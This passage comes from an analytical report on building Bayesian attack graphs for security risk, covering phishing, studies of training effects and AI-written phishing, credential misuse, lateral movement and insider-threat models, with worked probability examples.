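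In a Bayesian attack graph, the simplest way to include campaign quality is a parent node that all the recipients share. Suppose a campaign is strong with probability 0.1 and otherwise weak, and that each recipient is deceived with probability 0.182 by a strong campaign and 0.002 by a weak one. The mean is again 0.02, and the attacker deceives at least one of 200 people with probability 0.40. Two states are a crude replacement for a beta distribution, but the result is far closer to the 0.46 from that distribution than to the 0.98 from treating recipients as independent.

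### What a training node should contain

Many models also give the employee's node a parent called "training". In CySeMoL, for example, an untrained user gives in at more than three times the rate of a trained one. Three large field studies support a much smaller effect, if any.

Ho and colleagues randomly divided the staff into five groups of roughly 3,950. Anyone in a training group who clicked went straight to a page of training material, which was either static or interactive, and either generic or adapted to the message. Control group members who clicked saw only an error page.

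In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. About 6,000 took a lecture course, about 6,000 others took a lecture course with added exercises, and 462 had no training beforehand. Each employee then received one simulated phishing message.

In the oldest study, by Lain and colleagues, 14,733 employees each received eight messages between July 2019 and October 2020. Half of the employees were shown an optional training page whenever they took a dangerous action.

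| Study | Event | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Click | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Rozema and Davis | Click | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| Lain and colleagues | Dangerous action | 3.7% | 4.6% |

Ho and colleagues found the only benefit, an odds ratio of 0.905 (95% interval 0.863 to 0.950) after adjusting for the message and other factors. The odds are the probability of clicking divided by the probability of not clicking. Ho and colleagues also found no sign that staff who had recently completed the separate mandatory annual security course clicked less.

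Rozema and Davis's result is weaker evidence than their paper's title suggests. They had only 462 untrained people, so the difference between the groups is uncertain by nearly three percentage points either way. Their data rule out a threefold effect, but not the 1.7-point reduction that Ho and colleagues measured. They also saw signs that training raised clicks on easier messages and lowered them on the hardest ones, though they treat the overall pattern as not significant.

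Training seems to have done harm in the study by Lain and colleagues. Among employees who remembered the training page and answered a later questionnaire, 43% said that seeing it had made them feel safe, which may have made them less careful. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later experiment by some of the same researchers, found small improvements. However, according to Ho and colleagues, the trained employees did no better than colleagues who only received emails warning of consequences for failing again.

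The effects are small partly because few people read the material. In the study at UC San Diego Health, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with.

In the graph, an odds ratio of 0.905 turns a probability of 0.020 for an untrained employee into about 0.018 for a trained one. With 200 recipients, training everyone lowers the chance that at least one is deceived from 0.98 to 0.97 if they respond independently, or from 0.46 to 0.43 if the quality of the message varies. This assumes that training reduces usable access in the same proportion as clicks, which these trials didn't test. If there is room for only one parent node, it should be the quality of the message, because in the trial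 by Rozema and Davis click rates rose from 7.0% for messages rated easy to spot to 15.0% for those rated hard, a far larger gap than between trained and untrained staff.

A node for warning banners also has better support. Lain and colleagues showed some employees a warning above each simulated message. Employees who saw a short warning took 998 dangerous actions and those who saw a detailed one took 893, compared with 2,994 in a group of the same size that saw none. The size of this effect may not carry over to daily work because the company put the banners only on test messages, so employees could have learned that a banner meant an exercise.

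### Messages and voices made by AI

AI models can now write a different message for every recipient, which may raise the quality of large campaigns. The best-known figure comes from *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person. Their tool, which mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked up each participant on the web and wrote a personal message. Its messages had a 54% click rate, the same as messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. The rate was 56% when a person helped the AI.

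These rates don't transfer to a company's staff. The 101 participants were volunteers recruited around universities. They had signed up for what the researchers described as "targeted marketing emails", so they expected messages from strangers. They had also stated their affiliation and field of work, which helped the tool to find them. The participants were split into four groups, so if the groups were about equal, each 54% is uncertain by around 20 points either way.

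*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic population, 7,741 employees of a German university. The researchers started from email addresses alone and ran small open models on their own hardware, spending about $0.03 per message. Recipients clicked on 10.0% of the personalized messages, compared with about 4% of generic ones. One experienced researcher, who spent seven minutes on each of 100 messages, achieved a 24.2% click rate.

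The comparison with generic phishing needs two corrections. The AI's 10.0% click rate is per message sent, while the generic rates are per message delivered; per message delivered, the AI's rate is 10.4%. More importantly, only employees with information about them online received personalized messages, and such people also clicked more often on generic ones, at rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, averaging about 6%. Personalization therefore nearly doubled the click rate, rather than nearly tripling it, as in the headline comparison.

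The absolute rates are probably lower than a current attacker would achieve, because the university had told its staff that an exercise was coming and the models were much weaker than today's best. On the other hand, the researchers had exempted their sending server from the spam filter. The AI's messages worked worst on employees with the most public information. Czybik and colleagues found that longer profiles led the model to paraphrase more and use fewer concrete details, a weakness that better models may not share.

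Other studies measure responses that are even further from access. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written phishing emails 4.17 for realism, while a comparison group rated other phishing emails 3.77. The more personal an AI-written message appeared, the less suspicious people found it. This supports making personalization a cause of success in the graph, but ratings from people studying emails for an experiment can't be converted into the probability that a busy employee gives away a password.

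The same is true of voice phishing, which is done by telephone. Participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) listened to scam calls and did worse than chance at judging whether a person or an AI was speaking. AI voices with hesitations and breathing often passed as human, and some people mistook monotonous human speakers for machines. But recognizing an AI voice is a different event from disclosing a secret. A listener who believes the caller is human may still refuse, and one who notices a synthetic voice may comply anyway, since many legitimate companies use them. An analyst could use the result to argue that a synthetic voice doesn't hinder an attacker, but would still need a probability that the victim complies.

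### Reports that arrive in time

The last row of the event chain depends on staff as well as the attacker. The graph represents it with the report node introduced earlier, which lowers the probability of the later steps if somebody reports the message quickly.

People who have already been deceived rarely make that report. Lain and colleagues found that only 6% of the employees who took a dangerous action reported the message immediately. This figure excludes employees who were shown the training page, which would have told them about the deception. The earlier example of an employee with second thoughts used a 40% reporting rate, which gave an attacker with a stolen password a 0.68 chance of using it. With a 6% rate, the chance is 0.95.

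Reports from colleagues who recognized the message as phishing are more useful. In the same company, about 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of delivery and 30 to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that a campaign against 100 employees would draw 8 to 25 reports, one of them within five minutes "with high probability". By their figures, an average of 0.8 to 2.5 reports would arrive in that time. If employees report independently, the chance of at least one is between 0.55 and 0.92, which is high only at the upper end of the range.

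To prevent the first click, the first report also has to come before it. Rozema and Davis could compare the times of the first report and first click for 17 of their messages, and the report came first for nine. The median lead among those nine was about half an hour, and the security team needs some of that time to examine the report. Shin, Carley and Carley, in *Simulation of Human Organizations with Computational Human Factors Against Phishing Campaigns*, model this delay in a simulated software company with 235 users. A security employee takes 27 minutes on average to examine a suspicious message and then warns everyone, but the warning helps only those who read it. The 27-minute figure is an assumption taken from other work. If it is about right, a lead of half an hour is barely long enough, and the warning would go out before the first click in perhaps a quarter of campaigns. A later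 warning can still protect everyone who hasn't yet opened the message.

The number of recipients affects both reports and successes. The table uses the overall report rate of 9.6% that Rozema and Davis measured and the invented value of 0.02 for deception, and it treats recipients as independent.

| Recipients | At least one is deceived | At least one reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
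| 20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Someone will almost certainly report a large campaign, while a message to a single person will probably go unreported. A graph that gives every phishing node the same chance of detection therefore overstates the attacker's risk in a narrow attack. Message quality should also be a parent of the report node, because a message that deceives more people presumably alarms fewer of them. In the study by Lain and colleagues, the number of reports per campaign ranged from 832 to 2,538.

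### What exercises reveal about a skilled attacker

Simulated phishing overstates some parts of a real attack because the test messages bypass filters and clicking does the employee no harm. The filter bypass may matter less than it seems, since Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial security systems flagged only one of 3,949 messages.

In other ways the exercises are milder than real attacks. Rozema and Davis left out distressing stories, such as a family emergency, for ethical reasons. The company in the study by Lain and colleagues planned a message that imitated its chief executive, then canceled it because it caused confusion, which an attacker would welcome. The eight remaining messages imitated broad campaigns, and none was written for a particular person.

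An exercise also normally consists of one message, whereas a determined attacker can hold a conversation. *Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits*, by Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, distinguishes single-stage attacks from those in which the attacker uses information from one deception to carry out the next, sometimes over weeks. It also reports that 3 to 11% of recipients responded to phishing in several older studies, but 72% did in an experiment with 487 students at Indiana University. Greitzer and colleagues suspect that the more sophisticated attack explains the difference, though the participants were also young.

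A skilled attacker can also choose the target and the story, so the click rate of the most effective message in an exercise is a better starting point than the average. In the UC San Diego Health data, that message had a click rate of 30.8%, more than twice the average. Staff also differ between companies, and Lain and colleagues caution that their results may not generalize to those with very specialized IT workers, such as software firms.

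Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, bring together experts who argue for more meaningful measures of whether training works. For an attack graph, the most useful change would be to record the later events in the chain and report them separately for each message. Until organizations do that, an analyst can treat a targeted attack as a separate node with invented but explicit values. Suppose a skilled attacker writes to five engineers and gets usable access through each with probability 0.10. If they respond independently, the chance of getting access through at least one is $1-0.9^5$, or 0.41. The mass campaign against 200 people, with its varying quality, had nearly the same chance, 0.46. But someone would almost certainly report the mass campaign, while at the measured report rate there is a 0.60 probability that none of the five engineers would report the targeted attack.

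## Stolen and misused credentials

A successful phishing message often leaves the attacker with a password or a logged-in session. Attackers can also get credentials without deceiving anyone, for example by buying access to a company network from criminals who specialize in break-ins. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly analysis of security incidents, puts the typical price at about $700 for an ordinary account and about $1,300 for an administrator's. A node for "the attacker has a working credential" therefore needs several parents joined by OR, including phishing.

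### Four conditions that come apart

Holding a credential, passing the login check, being authorized to use the system, and using it for a legitimate purpose are four separate conditions. The table uses one engineer's account to show how some can be met when others are not.

| Situation | Holds a credential | Passes the login check | Authorized | Legitimate purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief has the password, but the system also wants a code | yes | no | no | no |
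| The thief gets the code as well | yes | yes | no | no |
| A colleague borrows the login to finish a shared task | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The engineer copies files for a competitor | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The engineer has forgotten the password | no | no | yes | yes |

A computer can check whether a credential is valid and whether the account has permission to open a file, but not who is typing or why. The second, third and fourth rows are all cases of credential misuse, and the system responds the same way in each.

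Holding a credential and passing the login check should be separate nodes, because defenses such as the code act between them. Authorization and purpose are not steps an outside attacker has to achieve. The engineer who copies files already holds a credential, can pass the login check and is authorized, so only the decision to misuse the access is uncertain.

### Why a credential node differs from an exploit node

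A patch can stop an exploit by fixing the flaw it relies on, but an attacker with a stolen credential uses the software as designed. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) describe in *Heat-ray* how this happens with Kerberos, a widely used system for logging in across a company network. When a user logs in, the computer stores a ticket that lets it act for the user without having the user re-enter the password for every request. An attacker who controls that computer can use the ticket too, without exploiting any flaw in Kerberos.

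Patching therefore does little against this kind of step. Verizon reviewed the recommended countermeasures for 157 known techniques for stealing credentials or gaining higher privileges. Patches help against only about 10% of the techniques, while restricting privileges helps against about 65%. These percentages count every technique equally, however often it is used.

The other difference is that a credential node stays true only until the organization revokes the credential or it expires, so its probability depends on how long that takes. Small organizations in Verizon's data had a median of seven credential leaks a year. Suppose that leaks come at random times and that each exposes one password, which works for another 30 days on average. The organization then has 7 × 30/365 = 0.58 working leaked passwords on an average day, and the chance of at least one is $1-e^{-0.58}$, or 0.44. At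 the same leak rate, the chance is 0.02 if leaked passwords work for one day on average and 0.99 if they work for eight months.

The assumption that every leak exposes a working password is probably too pessimistic, since many leaked passwords are out of date. But eight months is a plausible lifetime for a password that does work. Verizon found that half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in the cloud accounts of companies' suppliers were still unfixed after almost eight months.

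The analyst also has to decide whether the node covers a day or a year. Under the same assumptions, the chance that some leaked password works at some point during the year is above 0.99. An AND node that combines two such yearly probabilities gives the wrong probability if the attacker needs both passwords at once, because the two passwords may never work on the same day.

### Second factors, stolen sessions and resets

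Many systems require a second factor, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key. In the graph, "attacker logs in" then becomes an AND node whose parents are "attacker has the password" and "attacker gets past the second factor". The probability of the second parent has to be conditional on the first. Suppose the attacker obtains the password with probability 0.20 and a current code with probability 0.20. Multiplying gives 0.04, but someone who types a password into a fake page will probably type in the code as well, so the probability of obtaining both could be close to 0.20. Phishing-resistant login is meant to remove this dependence, because the user's device responds only to the genuine site and a fake page receives nothing that works elsewhere.

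An attacker who steals a session token (the data that keeps a user logged in) can skip the login and its second factor, according to SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a security vendor's commentary. The same holds for Kerberos, where the computer stores a ticket even if the user logged in with a smartcard. Device binding makes a session valid only on the device that started it. "Attacker uses a stolen session" is then also an AND node, with the parents "attacker has the session token" and "the service accepts the attacker's device". An attacker who controls the employee's own computer satisfies both.

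An attacker can bypass all of this through a help-desk reset, which the graph models as an OR alternative. The help desk issues new credentials to employees who forget passwords or lose phones, and an attacker may persuade it to do this for someone else's account. Verizon reports that attackers have had moderate success impersonating users who need a password reset. Because the attacker deceives a help-desk employee, training the account's owner does not change this node's probability. The owner may still notice that the old password has stopped working, and the graph can include that as a report node.

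This example uses invented probabilities and assumes the routes are independent. The attacker steals the password with probability 0.20, steals a session with probability 0.05, and obtains a reset with probability 0.03. An ordinary second factor fails with probability 0.10. In one in five session thefts, the attacker controls the employee's computer, so device binding doesn't stop the attack.

| Defenses | Login with stolen password | Stolen session | Help-desk reset | At least one succeeds |
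|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password only | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary second factor | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Phishing-resistant login | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Phishing-resistant login and device binding | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the help desk accounts for most of the remaining risk. Any further spending on the login itself would be wasted.

The zero for phishing-resistant login comes from how the technology is supposed to work. Verizon's report doesn't measure how many breaches it prevents, so an analyst who wants a cautious figure should use a small positive number. The zero also applies only to accounts that can't log in any other way. In one dataset Verizon examined, 37% of organizations had a cloud infrastructure administrator account with its second factor disabled. Suppose phishing-resistant login covers 95% of a company's accounts and the rest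 need only a password. A stolen password for a randomly chosen account then works with probability 0.05, but an attacker with 20 such passwords gets in with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 0.64.

Some credentials belong to programs and have no second authentication factor. In a recent campaign that Verizon describes, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an application that connects to the customer database service Salesforce, and used them to copy customers' data. In an attack graph, the node for such a token needs only one parent, the token's theft from the supplier.

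### One credential behind two steps

Suppose an attacker needs to get into two systems, such as a server with encrypted files and another with the key to them. The same account opens both, and the attacker steals its password with probability, say, 0.1. A graph with a separate "attacker steals the login" node for each system gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of getting into both. The correct probability is 0.1, because the one stolen password opens both systems.

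To get this right, the graph needs a single node for the credential, with an arrow to each system that it opens. Summing over the two states of that node gives

$$0.1 \times 1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 \times 0 = 0.1$$

The mistake makes the second system look like an extra layer of protection when it adds none. With three systems, the error grows from a factor of ten to a factor of a hundred. If the attacker needs only one of the two systems, the mistake instead overstates the probability of success, and the separate nodes give $1-0.9^2$, or 0.19, instead of 0.1.

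The error is easy to make with software that generates a login step for every system, and it is more common with single sign-on, where one login opens many systems. Separate accounts don't always solve the problem, since people reuse passwords. In the median organization that Verizon examined, about 6% of users had a password that they reused or that someone else also had. If there is a 10% chance that the two accounts in the example have the same password, the probability of getting into both is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, almost double the 0.01 for independent passwords.

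A second system lowers the attacker's probability of success if it requires something that the first doesn't. If the key server also requires an approval that the attacker obtains with probability 0.2, the probability of success falls from 0.1 to 0.02.

### How logins carry an attack from host to host

Stored logins let an attacker move between machines in what Dunagan and colleagues call an identity snowball attack. The attacker controls one computer and uses the identities of the people logged in there to take over other machines where those people have administrator rights. The attacker then does the same with the identities of the people logged in on those machines.

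Their attack graph contains machines, accounts and security groups (sets of accounts with common permissions), and an arrow from one to another means the first can control the second. The arrows come from logins, group memberships, and the administrator rights of accounts and groups. The data cover 8.5 days in March 2007 at one organization with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. Of 1,000 randomly chosen machines on which someone had logged in, 981 gave an attacker a route to more than 1,000 others.

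The tool, Heat-ray, proposes changes to permissions and login habits, and an administrator accepts or rejects them. After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, only 41 of 1,000 sampled machines still gave such a route. Simpler rules did much worse. For example, limiting each of the most powerful accounts to a single machine left more than 700 machines still giving such a route. The danger came from the combination of permissions, each of which had presumably seemed reasonable to whoever granted it.

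These results describe only which machines an attacker could reach, since each arrow is either present or absent. Dunagan and colleagues deliberately ignored when each login happened, assuming that people will log in to the same machines again. As a check, they also assumed the opposite, that tickets disappear immediately after login and no login recurs. An attacker starting from the median machine could still take over more than 700 machines within a day.

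The probability on a login arrow depends on how often the login occurs and how long the attacker can wait. Suppose an administrator logs in to a certain computer once every 20 workdays on average, at random times, and an attacker controls that computer for 10 workdays. The attacker captures the administrator's login with probability $1-e^{-0.5}$, or 0.39. If the administrator has rights on 500 other machines, the attacker can reach all 500 with probability 0.39 and none of them otherwise. A graph that treats the 500 machines as independent nodes repeats the shared-credential error on a larger scale, predicting that the attacker almost certainly gets about 200 of them.

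The 2007 measurements are old and come from one organization, but the problem persists. Verizon reports that in 16% of the organizations whose attack graphs it had, an attacker with an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of reaching a key administrator account or system. Highly privileged accounts logging in to ordinary machines were among the most common weaknesses. The 80% is presumably the share of starting points that have a route, and real attackers would miss some of those routes.

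Credentials also spread when people lend them to each other. *Modeling the Effects of Insider Threats on Cybersecurity of Complex Systems* (Baluta, Ramapantulu and colleagues, Winter Simulation Conference, 2017) simulates this with insiders who are all unwitting. The example company has a web server, a database server and two employees, Alice and Bob, who each have a workstation. Each employee has a vulnerability of 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, roughly the chance of falling for an attack.

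In Baluta and colleagues' model, raising Alice's vulnerability from 0.2 to 0.9 raised the average risk to the system from 0.21 to 0.52. Raising Bob's had no effect because his workstation had no known software flaw. The researchers then let Alice share her credentials with Bob with probability 0.2. This added attack paths because Bob could now be deceived while using Alice's workstation. The risk rose by up to 30% for the database server and up to 70% for Alice's workstation. The researchers conclude that users' vulnerability matters more than their interactions.

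That ranking is weakly supported. The paper varies vulnerability between 0.2 and 0.9 but reports only one probability of sharing, 0.2, so the ranking could easily depend on these values. All the inputs are assumptions, and the paper acknowledges that the model still needs validation. The model also lets an attacker succeed through a user only if the computer has a software flaw. If Bob gave away his password on a fully patched workstation, the model would show no harm, so it leaves out the main danger of a stolen credential. A more dependable finding is that sharing a login adds arrows to the graph, which can turn a careless person who seemed harmless into a route to the target.

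### What breach statistics can and can't supply

Verizon's newest report covers more than 22,000 breaches, meaning incidents with confirmed disclosure of data, between November 2024 and October 2025. Excluding breaches caused by errors or by insiders' misuse of their access, 13% began with credential abuse, down from 22% a year earlier, and 31% began with exploitation of software flaws. Part of the drop in credential abuse occurred because Verizon now has a separate category for pretexting, in which the attacker deceives someone in a live exchange, such as a phone call. Under the old method, credential abuse would have accounted for 16%.

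Credential abuse was the way in for 13% of breaches but occurred at some stage in 39%, because attackers often get in some other way, such as by phishing, and use credentials afterwards. If a graph has an arrow from phishing to a credential node, 39% is the better comparison for that node.

The 13% is the chance that a breach began with credential abuse, given that a breach happened and entered the dataset. A login node needs the probability that an attempt with a stolen credential succeeds, which neither percentage measures. If 13 of 100 breaches began with stolen credentials, the success rate was 0.10 if attackers tried stolen credentials 130 times, but 0.001 if they tried 13,000 times. Verizon's data can't distinguish these cases because they don't include failed attempts. An appendix to the report, by the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue, warns readers against confusing the two probabilities.

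The share of breaches that start with credentials can fall without credentials becoming safer. If 22 of 100 breaches start with credentials one year, and the next year that number stays the same while other breaches rise from 78 to 147, the share falls from 22% to 13%.

The percentages can be used to divide up a total breach probability. Suppose an organization has a 0.05 probability of a breach by outsiders in a year (an invented figure; a real one has to come from another source). If the organization resembles those in the dataset, the probability of a breach that starts with credential abuse is 0.05 × 0.13, or about 0.007, and the probability of one that involves credential abuse at any stage is about 0.02. These figures already include the chance that someone tries, so they can be used to check the graph's final result but don't belong in the conditional probability table of a login node.

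Verizon also found that half of the ransomware victims with a known credential leak had one within the 95 days before the attack became public. That alone doesn't show that leaks raise the risk of ransomware, because an organization with seven leaks a year at random times would have at least one in a given 95-day period with probability $1-e^{-7 \times 95/365}$, or 0.84. To find out, an analyst would need the same count for organizations that ransomware gangs didn't attack.

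## Insiders: access, intent and action

The main uncertainty in modeling an engineer who might copy files for a competitor is whether they will decide to steal. Nodes for phishing or stolen credentials do not represent that decision.

### Three conditions and six hard cases

A theft by an insider requires that a person has legitimate access, that the person knowingly decides to act against the organization, and that the act succeeds. Most people with access never consider stealing anything, and someone who has agreed to sell a file may lose their nerve or get caught at the door. For one person over one year, the probability of theft is

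$$P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{intent}\mid\text{access}) \times P(\text{success}\mid\text{access and intent})$$

In an invented example, an engineer certainly has access, decides to steal with probability 0.0005 and, having decided, succeeds with probability 0.4. The probability of a successful theft is then 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

Published definitions often blur the three conditions. Chinchani, Iyer and colleagues (2005), in *Towards A Theory Of Insider Threat Assessment*, find the boundary between insiders and outsiders too fuzzy to define precisely and treat every legitimate user as an insider, so their definition requires only access. Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, distinguish unintentional insiders, intentional insiders, and insiders of opportunity, who wait for a chance to act. Elmrabit (2018), in *A Multiple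 Perspective Approach for Insider Threat Risk Prediction in Cyber-Security*, lists seven categories, including theft of intellectual property and insiders in cloud computing. An employee who steals a design from a cloud service belongs to both of these categories, so the seven can't be the states of a single node, which is in exactly one state at a time.

The table applies the three conditions to cases that are hard to classify.

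| Case | Legitimate access | Knowingly acts against the organization | Insider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who takes a bribe to copy files | yes | yes | yes |
| Employee who copies files because of a threat to a relative | yes | yes | yes |
| Spy hired under a false identity | yes, through deception | yes, since before the hiring | yes |
| Departing employee who keeps copies of their own work | until the last day | depends on what they know of the rules | sometimes |
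| Contractor who sells a customer list | yes | yes | yes |
| Employee whom an attacker tricks into sending files | yes | no | no (an unwitting insider) |

Intent here doesn't require a personal motive. The threatened employee knows what they are doing, even without greed or resentment. In both the bribery and threat cases, the employee's decision also depends on an outsider's approach, so the graph needs an arrow from "outsider approaches employee" to "employee decides to steal".

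Insiders usually gain access before they form the intent to misuse it, but a spy has the intent first. Suppose two spies a year apply for jobs at a company, and its vetting independently lets each through with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one gets in during a given year is 0.19, however many honest employees the company has. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that ordinary background and identity checks may not stop capable agents of a state.

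The probability that a departing employee steals data depends on what counts as theft. Gelman and colleagues repeat a figure from the security company DTEX that 15% of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property, which is 300 times the invented 0.0005 above. The figure may include people who kept samples of their own work as well as people who took designs to a competitor, so an analyst should find out whom it counts before using it.

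Contractors belong in the insider count. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes them alongside employees in its section on insiders at AI companies. Deceived employees belong in the phishing part of the graph, because listing them under insiders too would count the same theft twice.

### Starting the attacker inside

The simplest way to add an insider is to move the attacker's starting point. Muñoz-González and colleagues start from the attacker's own machine. To model an insider, the analyst instead sets the nodes for an engineer's privileges to true and changes nothing else. The result is the probability that an engineer who tried to reach the target would succeed. It needs no base rate of malicious intent, because the analyst has assumed the intent.

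Chinchani and colleagues designed their key challenge graph for this question. Its vertices are hosts and people. At each vertex the attacker can pick up a key, which may be a password, a database record or other useful information. The edges are channels of communication, and many carry a challenge, such as a password prompt. Passing a challenge takes less effort with the right key. The attacker starts at one or more vertices inside the organization and keeps every key collected on the way. The analyst builds the graph backwards from the target, adding whoever has access to it, then wherever the keys are, and so on until there is nothing new to add.

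In the paper's example, a bank teller wants to get into the database of business accounts, which only managers handle. The teller knows that the manager rarely installs security patches. The lowest-cost attack is to break into the manager's computer, use the manager's credentials to obtain a session key from another server, and use that key on the database. Suppose these steps cost 3, 1 and 1, and a direct attack on the database costs 20 (the paper gives no figures for this example). The total is then 5. If patching the manager's computer raises the cost of the first step from 3 to 15, the total rises to 17. Raising the cost of that step beyond 18 achieves nothing more, because the direct attack then costs less.

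Part of the teller's advantage is knowing about the patches. An analyst who moves the starting point in a Bayesian attack graph to model an insider should therefore consider raising some of the later probabilities too, since they are usually set for an outside attacker.

Chinchani and colleagues found that checking every possibility to find the lowest-cost attack became impractical at around 15 vertices. A faster approximate method handled 200 to 300 vertices in 15 to 20 minutes, but for long attacks it gave costs well above the true minimum, which makes an organization look safer than it is. The costs also can't be converted into probabilities. A cost of 17 is better for the bank than a cost of 5, but neither gives the chance that a teller will steal. Chinchani and colleagues chose costs partly because they thought meaningful probabilities were much harder to obtain.

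*A Predictive Model of Insider Threat Based on Bayesian Network* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2013) also starts the attacker inside, but adds evidence from computer logs. Each attack step is a fixed sequence of operations that takes a user from one resource to the next. If the log contains two of a step's four operations in the right order, the step has a "confidence" of 50%. The user obtains the next resource only at 100%. AND and OR nodes combine the steps into a probability that the user reaches the target. An alarm sounds when this probability reaches a level that the manager sets, which was 0.85 in the experiment.

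Wang and colleagues call the method accurate, though they tested it only in simulation. The probability rose as the attack progressed in all four runs, but in two of them it ended at 0.83 and 0.82, too low to trigger the alarm.

The 50% is also easy to misread as the chance that the user is a thief. Suppose every thief performs the first two operations, 1% of honest employees perform them in a given week, and one employee in 100,000 begins a theft that week. Then only about one in 1,000 of the employees who performed both operations is a thief. To calculate that chance, the analyst needs the base rate of theft, which the "what if" approach leaves out.

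### A node for whether an insider exists

The probability of theft given a malicious engineer can't be compared with a yearly probability of theft by outsiders. To put both in one graph, the analyst can add a root node, "an insider exists", and give it a yearly probability.

Suppose a company has 10 administrators and 190 engineers, and each of them becomes a malicious insider in a given year with probability 0.0005, independently. An administrator who tries to steal the target succeeds with probability 0.9 and an engineer with probability 0.1. The probability of a successful theft is then

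$$1-(1-0.00045)^{10}\times(1-0.00005)^{190}\approx 0.014$$

The engineers account for about two thirds of this, though each is much less dangerous than an administrator.

Using a single root node for the whole company, with arrows to the privileges of both roles, makes the probability of theft about six times too high. The probability that at least one insider exists is 0.095. The attacker then gets both sets of privileges at once and fails only if both routes fail, so the theft succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91, and the total is 0.087. This in effect assumes that an administrator and an engineer always conspire. Each role needs its own node, and so do the spies, whose number depends on who applies.

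A root node also lets the analyst calculate the benefit of restricting access. *AI Security Priorities* notes that a 2024 RAND report on securing AI models prioritized reducing the number of authorized people. In the example, halving the number of engineers with access lowers the yearly probability from 0.014 to 0.009. This reduction would do little against a spy, who can apply for one of the remaining jobs.

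The 0.0005 is the weak point because such a number is hard to estimate. The root node doesn't make estimating it easier, but the graph at least shows the number that the total depends on.

### Modeling the decision

The analyst can give the intent node parents such as stress, money trouble or a refused promotion, instead of choosing a number for intent directly. *A Probabilistic Analysis Framework for Malicious Insider Threats* (Chen, Kammüller and colleagues, 2015) does this in the first of its two phases. It starts with a diagram of causes, a pattern from a collection of insider cases in which a dissatisfied employee plans to join a competitor and wants to take something with them. It then converts the diagram into a Bayesian network with the same arrows. For very dissatisfied employees, the table for the last node gives these probabilities, depending on whether the employee plans to join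 a competitor.

| Desire to steal | Planning to join | Unsure | Not planning to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| low | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Chen and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration and say that real ones are hard to obtain. If 10% of very dissatisfied employees are planning to leave for a competitor and 20% are unsure (invented figures), the chance that a very dissatisfied employee has a strong desire to steal is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.10. This isn't the probability of theft, because many people never act on such a desire. Chen and colleagues measure intention as a degree between 0 and 1, so a degree of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of an attack. The network also has no time period, so its output can't be used directly as a yearly probability.

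The second phase assumes that the employee has decided to attack and estimates how likely the attack is to succeed. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which someone chooses an action at each step and chance determines the result. Each state combines a place, such as an office or a file, with whether the insider has been caught. In the example, the insider gets into the office with probability 0.6 and is caught with probability 0.3. Treating these events as independent gives a 0.42 probability of entering without being caught. Independence is doubtful here. If getting caught always stopped the insider at the door, every successful entry would go unnoticed and the probability would be 0.60.

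The software then finds the sequence of choices that gives the insider the best chance of stealing the file without being caught. Suppose the office route succeeds unnoticed with probability 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21 and bribing a secretary with probability 0.16. An insider who gets caught on the first route can't try the second, so the better estimate for someone who must pick one is 0.21. An ordinary OR node would give 0.34, because it assumes the insider can try both whatever happens. If a night patrol halves the chance of success on the office route, the insider switches to the secretary, and the risk falls only to 0.16.

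Chen and colleagues use the same personal profile in both phases, so multiplying the average probabilities of the two phases can give the wrong result. Suppose half the staff are specialists, who decide to steal with probability 0.001 and succeed with probability 0.9 if they try, while the other half decide to steal with probability 0.003 and succeed with probability 0.1. Multiplying the averages gives 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001, but the correct probability of a successful theft is 0.0006. The person's role should therefore be a parent of both the intent node and the success node.

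Better data for the intent node are hard to find. Axelrad, Sticha and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian network model for predicting insider threats*, built a network of motives and psychology from the research literature and surveyed ordinary people to measure its variables. Such a survey can show how the variables vary together in the general population, but not how often any of them leads to a crime.

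Intent can also change while a person is employed. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) models each user as having a hidden state (loyal, negligent, disgruntled or malicious) and updates the probability of each state from logins, file access and emails. On a standard set of simulated employee activity, the method detected up to 28.3% of insiders before they took data out, with false positives below 1.6%. Two other methods detected almost none that early.

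### Scoring employees

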